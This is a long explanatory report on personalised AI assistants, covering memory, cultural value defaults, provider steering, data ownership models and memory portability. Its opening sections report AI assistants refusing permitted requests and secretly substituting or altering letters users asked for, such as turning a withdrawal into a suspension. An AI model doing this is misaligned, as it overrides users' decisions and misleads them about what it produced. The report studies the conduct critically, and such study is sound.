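In one of the public reports Yang collected, an assistant cited a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly as a reason to refuse an unrelated technical request. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant never to write complete code, and was delighted when it later refused a request for some. Unlike the first user, the programmer had asked for the restriction, much as Andrea had asked Bob to hold on to her keys.

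Yang tested whether models behave this way by having six of them advise a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. After ten rounds of conversation, the executive asked for a letter that contradicted the position they had been discussing, such as an offer to take the employee back. The models withheld the letter in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 produced it every time. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters, so the conversation caused the resistance.

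Of the 197 letters that models did write, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, often an apology. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses conveyed that decision. Another 36 told the board of a pause or delay instead, and in the remaining 45 the model withheld the email.

An assistant may be right to question a sudden reversal, as a sensible colleague would, but the models could have written the letter and given their opinion separately. When the executive asked for their opinion, they gave one based on the conversation in 268 of 270 cases, including every case in which GPT-5.5 had already written the letter as instructed. So a model can remember a user's earlier position without enforcing it. These are older models, and newer ones may handle such conflicts differently.

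Such changes can succeed. In Yang's experiment, people asked an assistant for a letter withdrawing their money from an imaginary start-up, and most of those who instead received a letter that only suspended the investment sent it. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the withdrawal, compared with 12% when it supplied the substitute. People who received the substitute rated the assistant as no more likely to be trying to change their mind than people whose assistant had complied did.

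Some of this may reflect second thoughts, since 43% of those whose assistant complied also ended up preferring suspension. The participants couldn't edit the letter and had no real money at stake, so they may have read it less carefully than they would outside the study. Even so, the result contrasts strikingly with Velez and colleagues'. Unlike a hidden argument, an altered document can work without changing the user's mind, as long as the user doesn't notice the alteration. This could matter more as people let assistants send emails and make bookings for them.

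The experiment doesn't show that knowing the user made the assistant more influential. When the assistant openly questioned the decision, 47% of participants sent the withdrawal if it cited their own earlier reasons and 55% did if it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang also tested history within a single conversation, not memory stored for months. Stored memory might have the same effect, since the app adds it to the same input, but nobody has tested this yet.

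### What providers can do and what they have done

Companies routinely use profiles to choose ads, but the evidence for using them to change beliefs is much weaker, and no study cited here documents a provider doing so covertly. In the nearest public case, which didn't involve profiles, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball in May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount. The incident showed that an assistant can push a message to a huge number of people, and that people notice when it does so clumsily.

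Altered answers and documents are the more serious possibility. In Yang's tests, models changed letters without any instruction to steer, which suggests that a provider could get them to do it deliberately. It could, for example, have the assistant favour a paying hotel chain whenever Nadia asked for a booking. The provider wouldn't need her profile for this, but the profile would help it choose whom to steer and make the altered answer look like good personal advice. Anyone who thinks that domination requires only the capacity to interfere already has reason for concern, even if no provider uses that capacity.

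Velez and colleagues are more reassuring about detection, because hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, where independent auditors could find it. Such audits work well when everyone who asks the same question gets a similar answer. But an auditor who opened a new account and asked about walking holidays would not see the answer Nadia gets. To find steering based on profiles, auditors would need accounts with long and varied histories, or users willing to share their own conversations. They would still have to distinguish a biased recommendation from one that suited the user.

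## Whose values a personalised assistant expresses

A provider can influence its users without trying to persuade them, because its model has default values. When Nadia asks whether her mother should move in with her, the answer will give some weight to family duty and some to her independence. If a billion people use one model with the same defaults, its makers' cultural assumptions spread with it.

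Critics call this cultural hegemony, which means that one group's beliefs and values are so dominant that they seem natural even to people outside the group. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci developed the idea to explain how a ruling class can lead by consent as well as by force. In debates about AI, critics usually worry that American values will displace others. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) quotes a French Senate report warning that English-speaking companies' lead in AI "risks strongly accentuating the cultural hegemony of the United States".

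Some evidence supports this worry. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models' answers tended to resemble those of Western cultures when the prompt named no culture. The bias depends partly on who builds the model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) cites tests in which American models favoured American positions on disputes with China, and Chinese models favoured Chinese ones. Defaults may also affect what users write. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes an experiment with people from India and the United States in which AI writing assistants shifted writing towards Western norms.

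Personalisation could disperse this influence. If each assistant adapted to its user's values, no single set of values would spread with the model.

### The case for adapting to each person

Before the big assistants had memory, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argued in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that models trained on people's ratings were already personalised to the raters and to the companies that wrote the raters' instructions. To align a model, that is, to train it to behave as people want, companies often paid people to rate its answers and then trained it to produce answers that score well. There were typically fewer than 100 raters, mostly in the US, and in one Anthropic project about 20 raters supplied 80% of the ratings. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

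Anthropic has since also trained Claude on written principles. This makes the values easier to inspect, but the company still chooses them.

Kirk and colleagues proposed adapting models openly to each user instead. Their example is an early OpenAI system that favoured Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised assistant could start from the user's own customs. It could also give users more control over how it behaves and serve people whose values differ from the raters'.

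In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) also described risks. An assistant that learns to agree with its user may reinforce the user's biases, and many such assistants could divide a society. An assistant may also make assumptions about people from their age or country, putting them in categories they never chose. Minority groups may have to do the most work, because the defaults suit them least.

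Because of these risks, they argued that personalisation needs limits and proposed three tiers. The law comes first and rules out some material, such as incitement to genocide. The companies that make the model and the app then add their own limits. Users can adapt the assistant only within the limits set by the first two tiers.

Companies have a lot of choice within their tier. One might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right views, while another allows only centrist ones. Either might do so for ethical or commercial reasons. Kirk and colleagues left open which principles companies should follow. They also noted that the maker of a widely used model constrains every app built on it, which they called "both an opportunity and a threat".

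### Three meanings of pluralism

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make AI reflect more than one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three versions of it. Suppose Ravi, who lives in Chennai, asks whether he should take a job abroad that his parents oppose.

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
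- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective, such as Ravi's own belief that he should live near his parents.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population would stay, it advises staying 70% of the time.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism because the model adopts one user's values. "Steerable" here means that the model follows a given perspective, not that a provider steers its users.

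Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to advising Ravi, who needs an answer that suits him rather than a random draw from his compatriots' opinions. Steerable pluralism fits him better, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone must decide which perspectives a model may adopt. They also warn that a perspective defined too broadly, such as "Indian", can hide differences among the people it is meant to represent.

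### Telling a model where the user lives

The simplest test of cultural adaptation is to tell a model the user's country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) did this with four models and 13 countries, including Egypt, in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, work and politics. They then measured the distance between each model's answers and those of people in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1.

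GPT-5.4's default answers in English were on average 0.343 away from the country's. Starting the question with a sentence such as "I am from Egypt" changed its answers by 0.166 but brought them only 0.007 closer to the country's. The other three models' results ranged from 0.007 further away to 0.038 closer. Asking GPT-5.4 how someone from the country would answer closed the gap by 0.073, or about a fifth. The model evidently had information about these countries that it did not use when a user said they came from one.

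That may be the right behaviour. The prompts asked for the option closest to "your view", and a user might not want an assistant's opinion about religion to depend on their nationality. The models predicted differences in religious belief fairly well but had trouble predicting differences in trust in institutions. In the 2023 study of GPT models, naming a culture usually reduced the bias, but for 19–29% of countries and territories it left the bias unchanged or increased it.

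Advice may be easier to shift than opinions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models about ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). Adding the user's country to the English question moved all three models' advice towards family and community, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. The baseline for each model was only ten answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

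Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than local values. These figures look unreliable, because the audit seems to use the wrong survey questions for some comparisons. It uses question 75 to measure views on gender roles and question 45 to measure views on divorce. Wedgwood and colleagues, using the same wave of the survey, list question 75 under trust in institutions and question 45 under traditional authority. Such mismatches affect at least five of the ten dilemmas, including the three with the largest gaps.

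### From a profile to a stereotype

An assistant could match the average Indian's values perfectly and still give Ravi poor advice. If his sister disagrees with most of her neighbours about whether women should work after marriage, an answer based on the Indian majority's values might suit her less well than a default based on the American majority's.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models distinguish a person from a group. They took 1,000 people's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions and had seven models answer the same questions, with and without a short profile of each person. The profile gave facts such as age, education, occupation and continent.

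For five of the seven models, the profile made the answers more like the person's own. The correlation for GPT-5.1 rose from 0.584 to 0.613, where 1 would be a perfect match. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than the person's own answers were. With another member of the same group in place of the model, the figure was about 50%.

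Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, though some of it is reasonable guessing. Someone who knows only a stranger's age and education will usually guess best by staying close to the average. The harm comes when an assistant treats the guess as knowledge of the person and bases its advice on it.

The team then replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments. All seven models' answers became less typical of the person's group, and GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81% to 32%. Zhong and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants should remember individual interactions instead of demographic labels. However, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, matched people's real answers less well after these conversations than with no information. The conversations may not have helped these models because a chat about investments reveals little about someone's religion.

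Stored memory may not solve this. In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues added notes about values from the survey to GPT-5.1's profiles as a form of memory. The share of people whose answers the model pulled towards their group rose from 81% to 93%. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that putting a user profile in memory changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

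A model may also infer a user's background without a profile. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research in which models linked users' names to cultural attributes, with strong biases for Korean, Indian and Russian culture. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández tested three small models in conversations with simulated users about stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. The models sometimes followed the stereotype over the user's own statement. For example, one treated a man as a woman after he discussed clothing design.

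Real conversations contain fewer such clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues gave models thousands of real conversations, each followed by a question about a subject such as salary, benefits or law. Any differences in advice between demographic groups were small. The largest gap in recommended salary was about $570, whereas individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, also guessed users' characteristics, but for five of the seven it was no more accurate than always choosing the most common answer.

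One ordinary chat therefore seems unlikely to make an assistant treat Ravi as a typical Indian, but a memory that records his city, job and religion could do so more easily. The maker's values have less influence on Ravi if the assistant adapts to what he has said he values. If it adapts to his nationality instead, he gets the model's idea of India, which also comes from its training.

### Two users and one rule

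Suppose adaptation works well, and after a year with the same provider, Nadia and Ravi each have an assistant that suits them. When Nadia asks about her mother moving in, her assistant gives the blunt recommendation she prefers. When Ravi asks about the job abroad, his helps him look for a compromise his parents could accept. Someone comparing the two answers might think they came from different companies.

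One night the provider adds a rule that, in family disputes, its assistants must list the options and suggest a counsellor instead of recommending a course of action. The next morning, Nadia doesn't get her blunt recommendation. Ravi, who would sooner ask an uncle than a stranger, gets a suggestion to see a professional. Both replies still have the right tone and mention the right relatives.

The provider did not have to read either profile to do this, and neither user changed a setting. The rule is based on the assumption that a professional is the right person to consult about a family dispute, though it may have seemed culturally neutral to the people who wrote it. Every user's assistant now applies that assumption, however much the assistants differed before. Personalisation may make the change harder to notice, since each user sees only their own version.

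A provider might have good reasons for such a rule, and some limits should override a user's values. If Ravi wanted help pressuring his sister into a marriage she had refused, a rule against helping him would protect her. Kirk and colleagues' 2024 paper mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would allow people to personalise an assistant as long as they harm nobody else. That principle supports a rule protecting Ravi's sister, but gives much less support to one that stops the assistant from advising Ravi about his own career.

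### The same users with their own profiles

Now suppose Nadia and Ravi keep their profiles on their own computers and send the relevant parts to the same model with each question. They can read and correct the profiles themselves. The provider still sees what they send, but it no longer has a full record to use for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements. If Ravi dislikes the new rule, he can take his profile to another company that day without explaining his family again.

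The rule still applies to both. Ravi could add "never send me to a counsellor" to his profile, but in Kirk and colleagues' scheme a user's preference can't override a company's limit. The model also keeps its default values and its tendency to fill gaps in a profile with stereotypes. Holding the profile helps with three of the four tests of control (inspection, leaving and deciding its uses), but the provider still decides how far the assistant may adapt.

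Adaptation within limits can still give users more control, even when the provider stores the profile. Most of what Ravi asks, from wedding plans to letters to his landlord, may never come near a limit, and for those requests an assistant that reflects his values is better than one that reflects the values of a few dozen American raters. But the power to set the limits remains as concentrated as it was when everyone used the same defaults, and the provider can still change the range of possible answers for all its users at once.

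Ravi's ability to leave limits that power only if other models differ enough to be worth switching to. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by only 0.03 points on the five-point scale, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was over 0.4 points less individualist than either. This comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful survey questions, because all three models were given the same ones. Ravi would have gained little by switching between the first two, but might have noticed a difference with Gemini. He could also run an open-weight model himself, so that no company could change the model's rules overnight, though it would still have the values its makers trained into it.

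## What it would mean to own a memory

Nadia and Ravi can gain some control over their profiles by storing them on their own computers. Many people want the law to go further and make users the owners of their data, wherever it is stored. The US politicians Andrew Yang and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for this, as Viljoen (2021) recounts in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*.

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, which different people can hold separately. A landlord owns a flat, for example, but the tenant can usually keep the landlord out. For an assistant's memory, six rights matter most.

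| Right | What it allows | Who has it today |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Seeing every entry | The provider; Nadia in part, since memory pages can leave things out |
| Correct | Changing a wrong entry | The provider; Nadia for the entries she can see |
| Copy | Taking the entries elsewhere | The provider; Nadia in part |
| Exclude | Stopping others from using the memory | Mostly the provider |
| Earn | Making money from its use | The provider |
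| Destroy | Deleting it for good | The provider; Nadia too, though deletion may be slow or incomplete |

Nadia already partly holds four of these rights. The provider mostly keeps the other two, the rights to exclude others from the memory and to earn money from it, which have the most commercial value. A law that made her the "owner" without saying which rights she gained might change very little.

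### Three entries with no obvious owner

It is also unclear which entries would belong to her. The note that she is vegetarian looks like the easiest case, because she supplied the fact, but at most she could own this record of it. Her friends and the staff at several restaurants also know she is vegetarian, and her ownership can't oblige them to forget it.

Nadia and the provider together produced the record of her eleven questions about a sore knee. She asked the questions, and the provider's system logged when she asked them. A shop keeps similar records of its sales, and customers don't usually claim to own those.

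An assistant might infer that a user is anxious about her health and save that in its memory. If each entry belonged to whoever produced it, the provider would own this one, even though it is the entry she has most reason to want to control.

Alternatively, each entry could belong to the person it describes. Nadia would then own the line about her anxiety, and her partner would own the note that he can't eat peanuts. If Nadia's eleven questions were about her mother's knee, her mother would have a claim to them. But the provider may not know whose knee it is, so it couldn't tell who owned the record.

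These problems become easier if the law assigns each right separately, without having to decide who owns the entry. Nadia needs to be able to read and correct the line about her anxiety, whoever wrote it. Her partner could reasonably object if she sold the note about peanuts, but not if she used it to plan dinner.

### The case for user ownership

Most American and European legal scholars have rejected the idea that people own data about themselves, as Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation instead give people specific rights over data that companies hold. Jurcys and colleagues think this approach leaves the companies as owners in practice.

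Some argue that people should own their AI twins, which are digital replicas of real individuals. One example is DigiDan, a language model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They say Western property law recognises ownership of a thing when it is clearly defined, one person has exclusive control of it, and it has value to that person.

Data scattered across companies' servers fails these tests. But Nadia could gather copies of her data in storage that only she can open, on her phone or in a private cloud account. The limits of the storage would define the asset, her password would give her exclusive control, and the collection would be valuable to her. Jurcys and colleagues conclude that she would own the data. They argue that she would therefore own the twin built from it, because the data makes the twin distinctive, while the software can be replaced.

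They distinguish twins from ordinary assistants, which carry out tasks without representing anyone. This distinction is already blurred, because their classification includes twins that manage tasks and write to people on someone's behalf, as some assistants do.

A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only data that Nadia already controls. Jurcys and colleagues say that her ownership would not extend to information held elsewhere, so her provider could keep using the profile on its servers. Because ownership in this sense follows from control, she could not use it to gain control of that profile.

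Legal ownership could still help her keep control. Jurcys and colleagues insist that a company hosting someone's twin must not be able to cut that person off from it, and a property right would give the person grounds to object. Ownership might also help if a provider failed. When 23andMe went bankrupt, state attorneys general negotiated customers' deletion rights only after the genetic data had become part of the company's bankruptcy estate, according to Chen and colleagues. Creditors might have had a weaker claim to the data if customers had owned it.

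There is also an economic case for consumers owning their data. Any number of companies can use the same data at once, so economists call it nonrival. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) argues that companies may hoard the data they own for fear that competitors will use it to replace them. Consumers who owned the data would not have this fear and could sell it to everyone who wanted it.

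Their 2019 working paper gives the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. If each hospital network keeps its images to itself, each program is trained on images from only a fraction of the patients. If patients owned the images and sold them widely, competing developers could all train on the full set.

In a numerical example in that paper, Jones and Tonetti compared three arrangements with the best possible outcome, in which companies shared 56% of data with one another after allowing for privacy. Consumers who owned their data sold 49% of it. Companies that owned the data sold only 13% but used all of it themselves, more than consumers would have chosen. Consumer ownership achieved 99.5% of the best possible welfare, company ownership 92.5%, and a ban on selling data 39.6%. The figure for the ban was so low partly because they assumed that every company's data is equally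 useful to all the others.

Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for a real economy. Their model also suits training data better than Nadia's profile. It treats data as material for improving products and leaves out its use in setting prices. Data can help improve products even when it is anonymous, since a photograph of a mole is just as useful to a developer without the patient's name. But a list of what Nadia worries about after midnight is valuable mainly to someone who wants to deal with her.

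### What owners can't protect and what they sign away

Viljoen opposes data ownership because data about one person also affects others. She argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave, and then apply the results to anyone who shares the group's features. Suppose thousands of people with bad knees sell their chat histories to an insurer. The insurer could learn which questions tend to come before an expensive operation, and charge Nadia more when she asks them. Owning her own history would not prevent this, even if she never sold it, because the insurer learned the pattern from other people's histories.

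This objection applies most strongly to data that companies pool. A provider that wants to steer Nadia in particular still benefits from her record, so rights over that record could protect her from the provider even if they didn't protect her from the insurer.

Owners can also sell their data, but Viljoen doubts that they would get a fair deal. Individual users are isolated from one another and know little about how companies make money from data. One person's data is worth almost nothing by itself, so a buyer doesn't need any particular seller. Sellers also tend to underestimate the risk to their privacy, which grows as companies combine data and find new uses for it. People who tagged their friends in online photos in 2009 could not have known that companies working with the police would use the tags for facial recognition ten years later.

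Poorer people would face the most pressure to sell their profiles. If a provider offered its best plan free to anyone who handed over their profile, people who couldn't afford the plan would have to choose between it and their privacy.

A provider might not need to pay to use a memory that the user owns. Video game companies let players design characters, but the terms of use typically give players only a limited licence to use them, as Jurcys and colleagues note. An assistant's terms could similarly require each new user to grant the provider a permanent licence to their memory. The user would still own the memory, but the provider could do everything with it that it does now.

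Lawmakers could prevent this by making some of the six rights impossible to give up. Nadia could then license her memory to a company without ever losing the right to read, correct or delete it. Such rights would be less like ordinary property and more like the rights data protection law already provides.

### A market in memories

Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market in which companies buy licences to use people's memories. They assume that every memory is authentic and that everyone knows how buyers will use it, so any remaining problems can't be due to fraud or ignorance.

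In the simplest version, the memory's quality is fixed. Buyers value a licence at different amounts, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The owner charges everyone the same price, so selling to a share *n* of buyers requires a price of 1 − *n* and brings in revenue of *n*(1 − *n*). Each use also harms the person the memory describes by an amount λ, for example because a buyer could use the memory to exploit them.

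Suppose λ is 0.6. A licence then benefits society only if the buyer values it at more than 0.6, which is true of 40% of buyers. The two possible owners make different choices:

- A platform that owns the memory ignores the harm and maximises *n*(1 − *n*). It licenses the memory to 50% of buyers, at a price of 0.5. For a fifth of these buyers, the licence is worth less than the harm it causes.
- A user who owns the memory takes the harm into account and maximises *n*(1 − *n*) − λ*n*. She licenses it to only 20% of buyers, because she is the only seller and makes more money by charging 0.8.

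The platform makes the same choice regardless of the harm, while the user always licenses the memory to half the optimal number of buyers.

| Harm per use (λ) | Platform owner | User owner | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 10% | 20% |

A user can have the right to earn from a memory without the right to decide who uses it. Giving her a share of the revenue doesn't change the platform's licensing decision. If the platform pays Nadia 30%, the remaining 70% is still largest when it licenses to half the buyers. A fee for each use does change the decision, and if the fee is 0.6, the platform reduces its licensing to 20% of buyers, as Nadia would if she owned the memory.

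### Who keeps the memory up to date

A real memory goes out of date unless someone maintains it. In the full model, the user maintains it by giving feedback and the platform by improving its software. Both take effort, and no contract between them can specify all of it.

Suppose Nadia could add £10 to the value of her memory by making a correction that costs her £6 in time and trouble, and the provider could add another £10 by making a software improvement that costs it £6. Both changes are worth making. But if they split every gain equally, each receives £5 for work that costs £6, so neither does it. If Nadia receives £7 of every £10, she makes her correction, but the provider receives only £3 and doesn't make its improvement. No fixed split leads both of them to do the work, because each would need more than £6 of every £10.

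Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For both parties to put in the ideal amount of effort, each would have to receive the full gain from any improvement, so the payments would add up to twice the gain. A budget-balanced arrangement pays out only what the memory brings in, so it cannot get ideal effort from both. An outside subsidy could, and so could a way to verify effort and pay for it directly.

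If one side owns everything, the other has no financial reason to help maintain the memory. The better owner then depends on how harmful the uses are and whose work contributes more. When λ is 0.5 or higher, user ownership always does better in this version of the model, partly because a platform owner spends too much improving a memory whose use does so much harm. When λ is 0.1, user ownership does better only if the user's work is at least 1.22 times as productive as the platform's.

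Chen and colleagues generally favour ongoing payments to both sides over giving everything to one owner. If a company bought Nadia's memory outright for a single payment, she would have no reason to correct it afterwards.

The same reasoning leads to their most surprising result, which is that licensing a memory more widely can leave less of it in future. Each extra licence brings the user more harm, which gives her less reason to keep the memory accurate. Suppose that λ is 0.6, the platform keeps all the revenue, and the user gets a benefit of 0.5 from having an accurate memory for her own purposes. If the two sides' work is equally productive, the amount of new memory they produce is proportional to

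(0.5 − 0.6*n*) + *n*(1 − *n*)

When 20% of buyers have a licence, the user's incentive is 0.38 and the platform's is 0.16, for a total of 0.54. When 50% do, the user's is 0.20 and the platform's is 0.25, for a total of 0.45, which is a sixth less. The platform works harder, but not enough to make up for the user's lost effort. In the long run, the stock of useful memory also shrinks by a sixth.

Users might also start to mislead the system. In the model, a user disguises her behaviour if she knows that companies are exploiting her memory and she receives too little compensation. Telling users what is happening without paying them can therefore make memories less accurate. Chen and colleagues recommend both telling users and paying them.

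### How far the model applies

Chen and colleagues tested this theory only on simulated data. In their artificial economy, the model correctly predicted whether wider licensing would increase or reduce the stock of memory about 84% of the time. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the simple pattern of demand they started with, but real users may behave differently. The model has only one platform, each memory describes only one person, and a single sum of money represents all the harm.

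Chen and colleagues also say their conclusions would be overturned if users contribute almost nothing to keeping their memories accurate, in which case platform ownership could be the efficient arrangement. In the ChatGPT logs, researchers seldom found that a user had asked for an entry to be saved, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously. But users also keep a memory current by continuing to chat, and the logs don't show how much a typical user's corrections improve it.

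The model describes selling a memory to other parties, which is very different from using one's own assistant. When Nadia gives her profile to a second assistant to plan her dinners, she benefits and nobody buys a licence. The comparison between the two owners also leaves out any benefit users get from the memory kept about them. In practice, this benefit gives Nadia a reason to correct mistakes even if the provider owns the record.

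The finding that wider use can shrink the stock of memory is a reason to be cautious about selling memories, but a weak argument against letting users move theirs. Chen and colleagues themselves want regulators to require portability. They argue that naming the user as owner would change little if she still couldn't take the memory elsewhere or see how companies were using it.

### Duties in place of ownership

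A doctor's duty of confidentiality protects patients whether or not they own their medical notes. Doctors are fiduciaries, which means they must act in their patients' interests. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar duties to their users, who have to trust them with personal information and can't easily check what they do with it. Balkin proposed lighter duties than a doctor's, so that the companies could still make money from the data.

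For Nadia, the main advantage is that nobody would have to decide who owned the line about her anxiety. Her provider would have a duty not to use it against her, whether she had stated it or the system had inferred it. The provider could still show her a labelled hotel advertisement, but it could not use what it knew about her knee to mislead her into booking an unsuitable hotel.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that a company's directors already have duties to the company and its shareholders, which can conflict with users' interests. The conflict is sharpest when a company depends on targeted advertising, because it profits from gathering users' data and holding their attention. Khan and Pozen also worried that the proposal would leave the largest companies' market power intact and distract from stronger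 reforms.

Their criticism applies less to a provider that earns its money from subscriptions, although that company still has a reason to make leaving difficult. Courts would also have to decide what loyalty requires of an assistant. For example, the provider whose assistant refused a technical request because of the user's poor sleep might defend the refusal as concern for the user's welfare. A useful duty of loyalty would therefore have to include following the user's current instructions, unless doing so would harm someone else or break the law.

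Users could also appoint someone to manage their data. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their data in a legal trust. An independent trustee would exercise their data protection rights and negotiate with companies on their behalf. People could choose among many trusts with different aims and switch later.

Delacroix and Lawrence call ownership a "poor answer" to the problem of control. Jurcys and colleagues object that a trust needs property to manage, so the people who set it up must own something first. One possible reply is that the trustee could manage people's legal rights over the data instead of the data itself, where national law allows this.

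A data cooperative has a similar purpose, but its members run it, typically with one vote each. This gives them more say than a trust would but takes more of their time. Either arrangement would strengthen users in the way Emerson described, by uniting the weaker parties. A provider can ignore Nadia's objection to a new privacy policy more easily than one from a trustee who speaks for a million users.

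Neither arrangement fully addresses Viljoen's concern, because a trust or cooperative serves its members, but their data also affects people who never joined. Viljoen wants more democratic institutions that can weigh everyone's interests, including those of people whose data the company never collected.

Some recent proposals concern the assistant itself. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on the law governing human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, who must be loyal to the people they represent. Kolt warns that the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, such as monitoring, may not work well for AI systems that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

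*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes letting users choose an AI agent to operate their online accounts, even if the platform would rather forbid it. It argues that a platform's power to block such agents weakens users' bargaining position and discourages investment in the agents. Users could withdraw their permission at any time, the agent could do only what they had authorised, and others could audit its actions.

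With this right, Nadia could have another company's agent log in to her assistant every week, read the memory page, correct mistakes and delete anything about her knee. The agent could not reach entries that the page leaves out. It would also learn a lot about her, so she would need some assurance about the company behind it as well.

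## What can be moved from one assistant to another

An agent that can read Nadia's memory page could also copy it into a rival assistant, but she can already copy much of her record herself, without an agent or a new right. Her gain depends on how much of the record's value carries over (the share φ in the switching model) and on what her old provider keeps.

Services can offer portability in three grades:

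- copying out, where the user receives her data as a file or as text
- loading in, where a rival accepts that copy and its assistant uses it
- a standing link, where both services read and update the same memory, so that a correction made in one appears in the other

Most big assistants let users export their data, and several began letting them import it during 2026. One-off transfers directly between companies were rare in March 2026, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*, and ongoing connections between rival assistants are still mostly proposals. Moure and colleagues suggest a memory "hub" chosen by the user, which apps would read from and write to through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI apps to outside data. They want the hub to have security similar to open banking's, in which customers let one company's app read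 their account at another.

### A copy is not a move

If Nadia copies her chats from ChatGPT to Gemini, OpenAI still has the originals, Google has a second set, and there is probably a third in her downloads folder. She can now leave ChatGPT more easily, but she has no more say over what OpenAI does with its copy.

To complete the move, she would have to delete the original, and the audits found that users can't be sure when a deletion has worked. Before deleting it, she should check that the new copy is usable. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* warns that nobody can undo a reset of Claude's memory.

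Data that a user leaves with an old provider can end up with a company the user never chose. *AI Weekly*, published by the US privacy group EPIC, reports that the chat logs of 20 million users of the chatbot company Character.AI have entered a bankruptcy sale. Those users could include people who had switched to another app but left their old accounts open.

Leaving the original in place lets Nadia try a rival for a month and, if she dislikes it, go back to her old assistant with its memory intact.

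### When the import tools arrived

For years users could download their chats, but almost no other assistant could import them. Lynch Insights' *The Cost of Switching* describes one person's attempt to move theirs from ChatGPT. The main file in the export was over 100 megabytes, and its text was mixed in with computer code. Claude had no import function, and the files were too large for Gemini to read from Google Drive.

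By October 2025, Claude users could bring over ChatGPT memories by hand, though Tom's Guide's *Claude Memory just launched and it syncs with ChatGPT* noted that there was no one-click importer. Anthropic's copy-and-paste tool followed in March 2026, when AlternativeTo's *Claude's memory feature lets you import your preferences & context* reported it as new. Anthropic's own undated page, *Switch to Claude without starting over*, promises to import "what matters in under a minute".

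On 26 March 2026, Google announced one tool for importing memories and another for importing full chat histories (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). It was still advertising both in November (Google, 2026, *ICYMI*). Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), a newsletter post from 31 October that gives no start date. The post lists no import tool for ChatGPT, the assistant with the most users.

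### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Suppose Nadia wants to leave ChatGPT. She requests an export in the settings and waits for a download link. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the link can take up to seven days to arrive. It expires after 24 hours and leads to a ZIP file containing her chat history and "other relevant account data". A guide for The AI Memory Method, a product that reads these exports, lists account details and ratings of ChatGPT's replies among the contents. The file may not include her saved memories, which Zaman and Hoque believe OpenAI has stopped exporting.

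Claude's import tool takes a written summary, not the ZIP, so the ZIP is little more than an archive for a move to Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to paste into the old assistant, with instructions to list every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible, and to confirm that the list is complete. Nadia pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts what it identifies as key information and saves it as separate entries.

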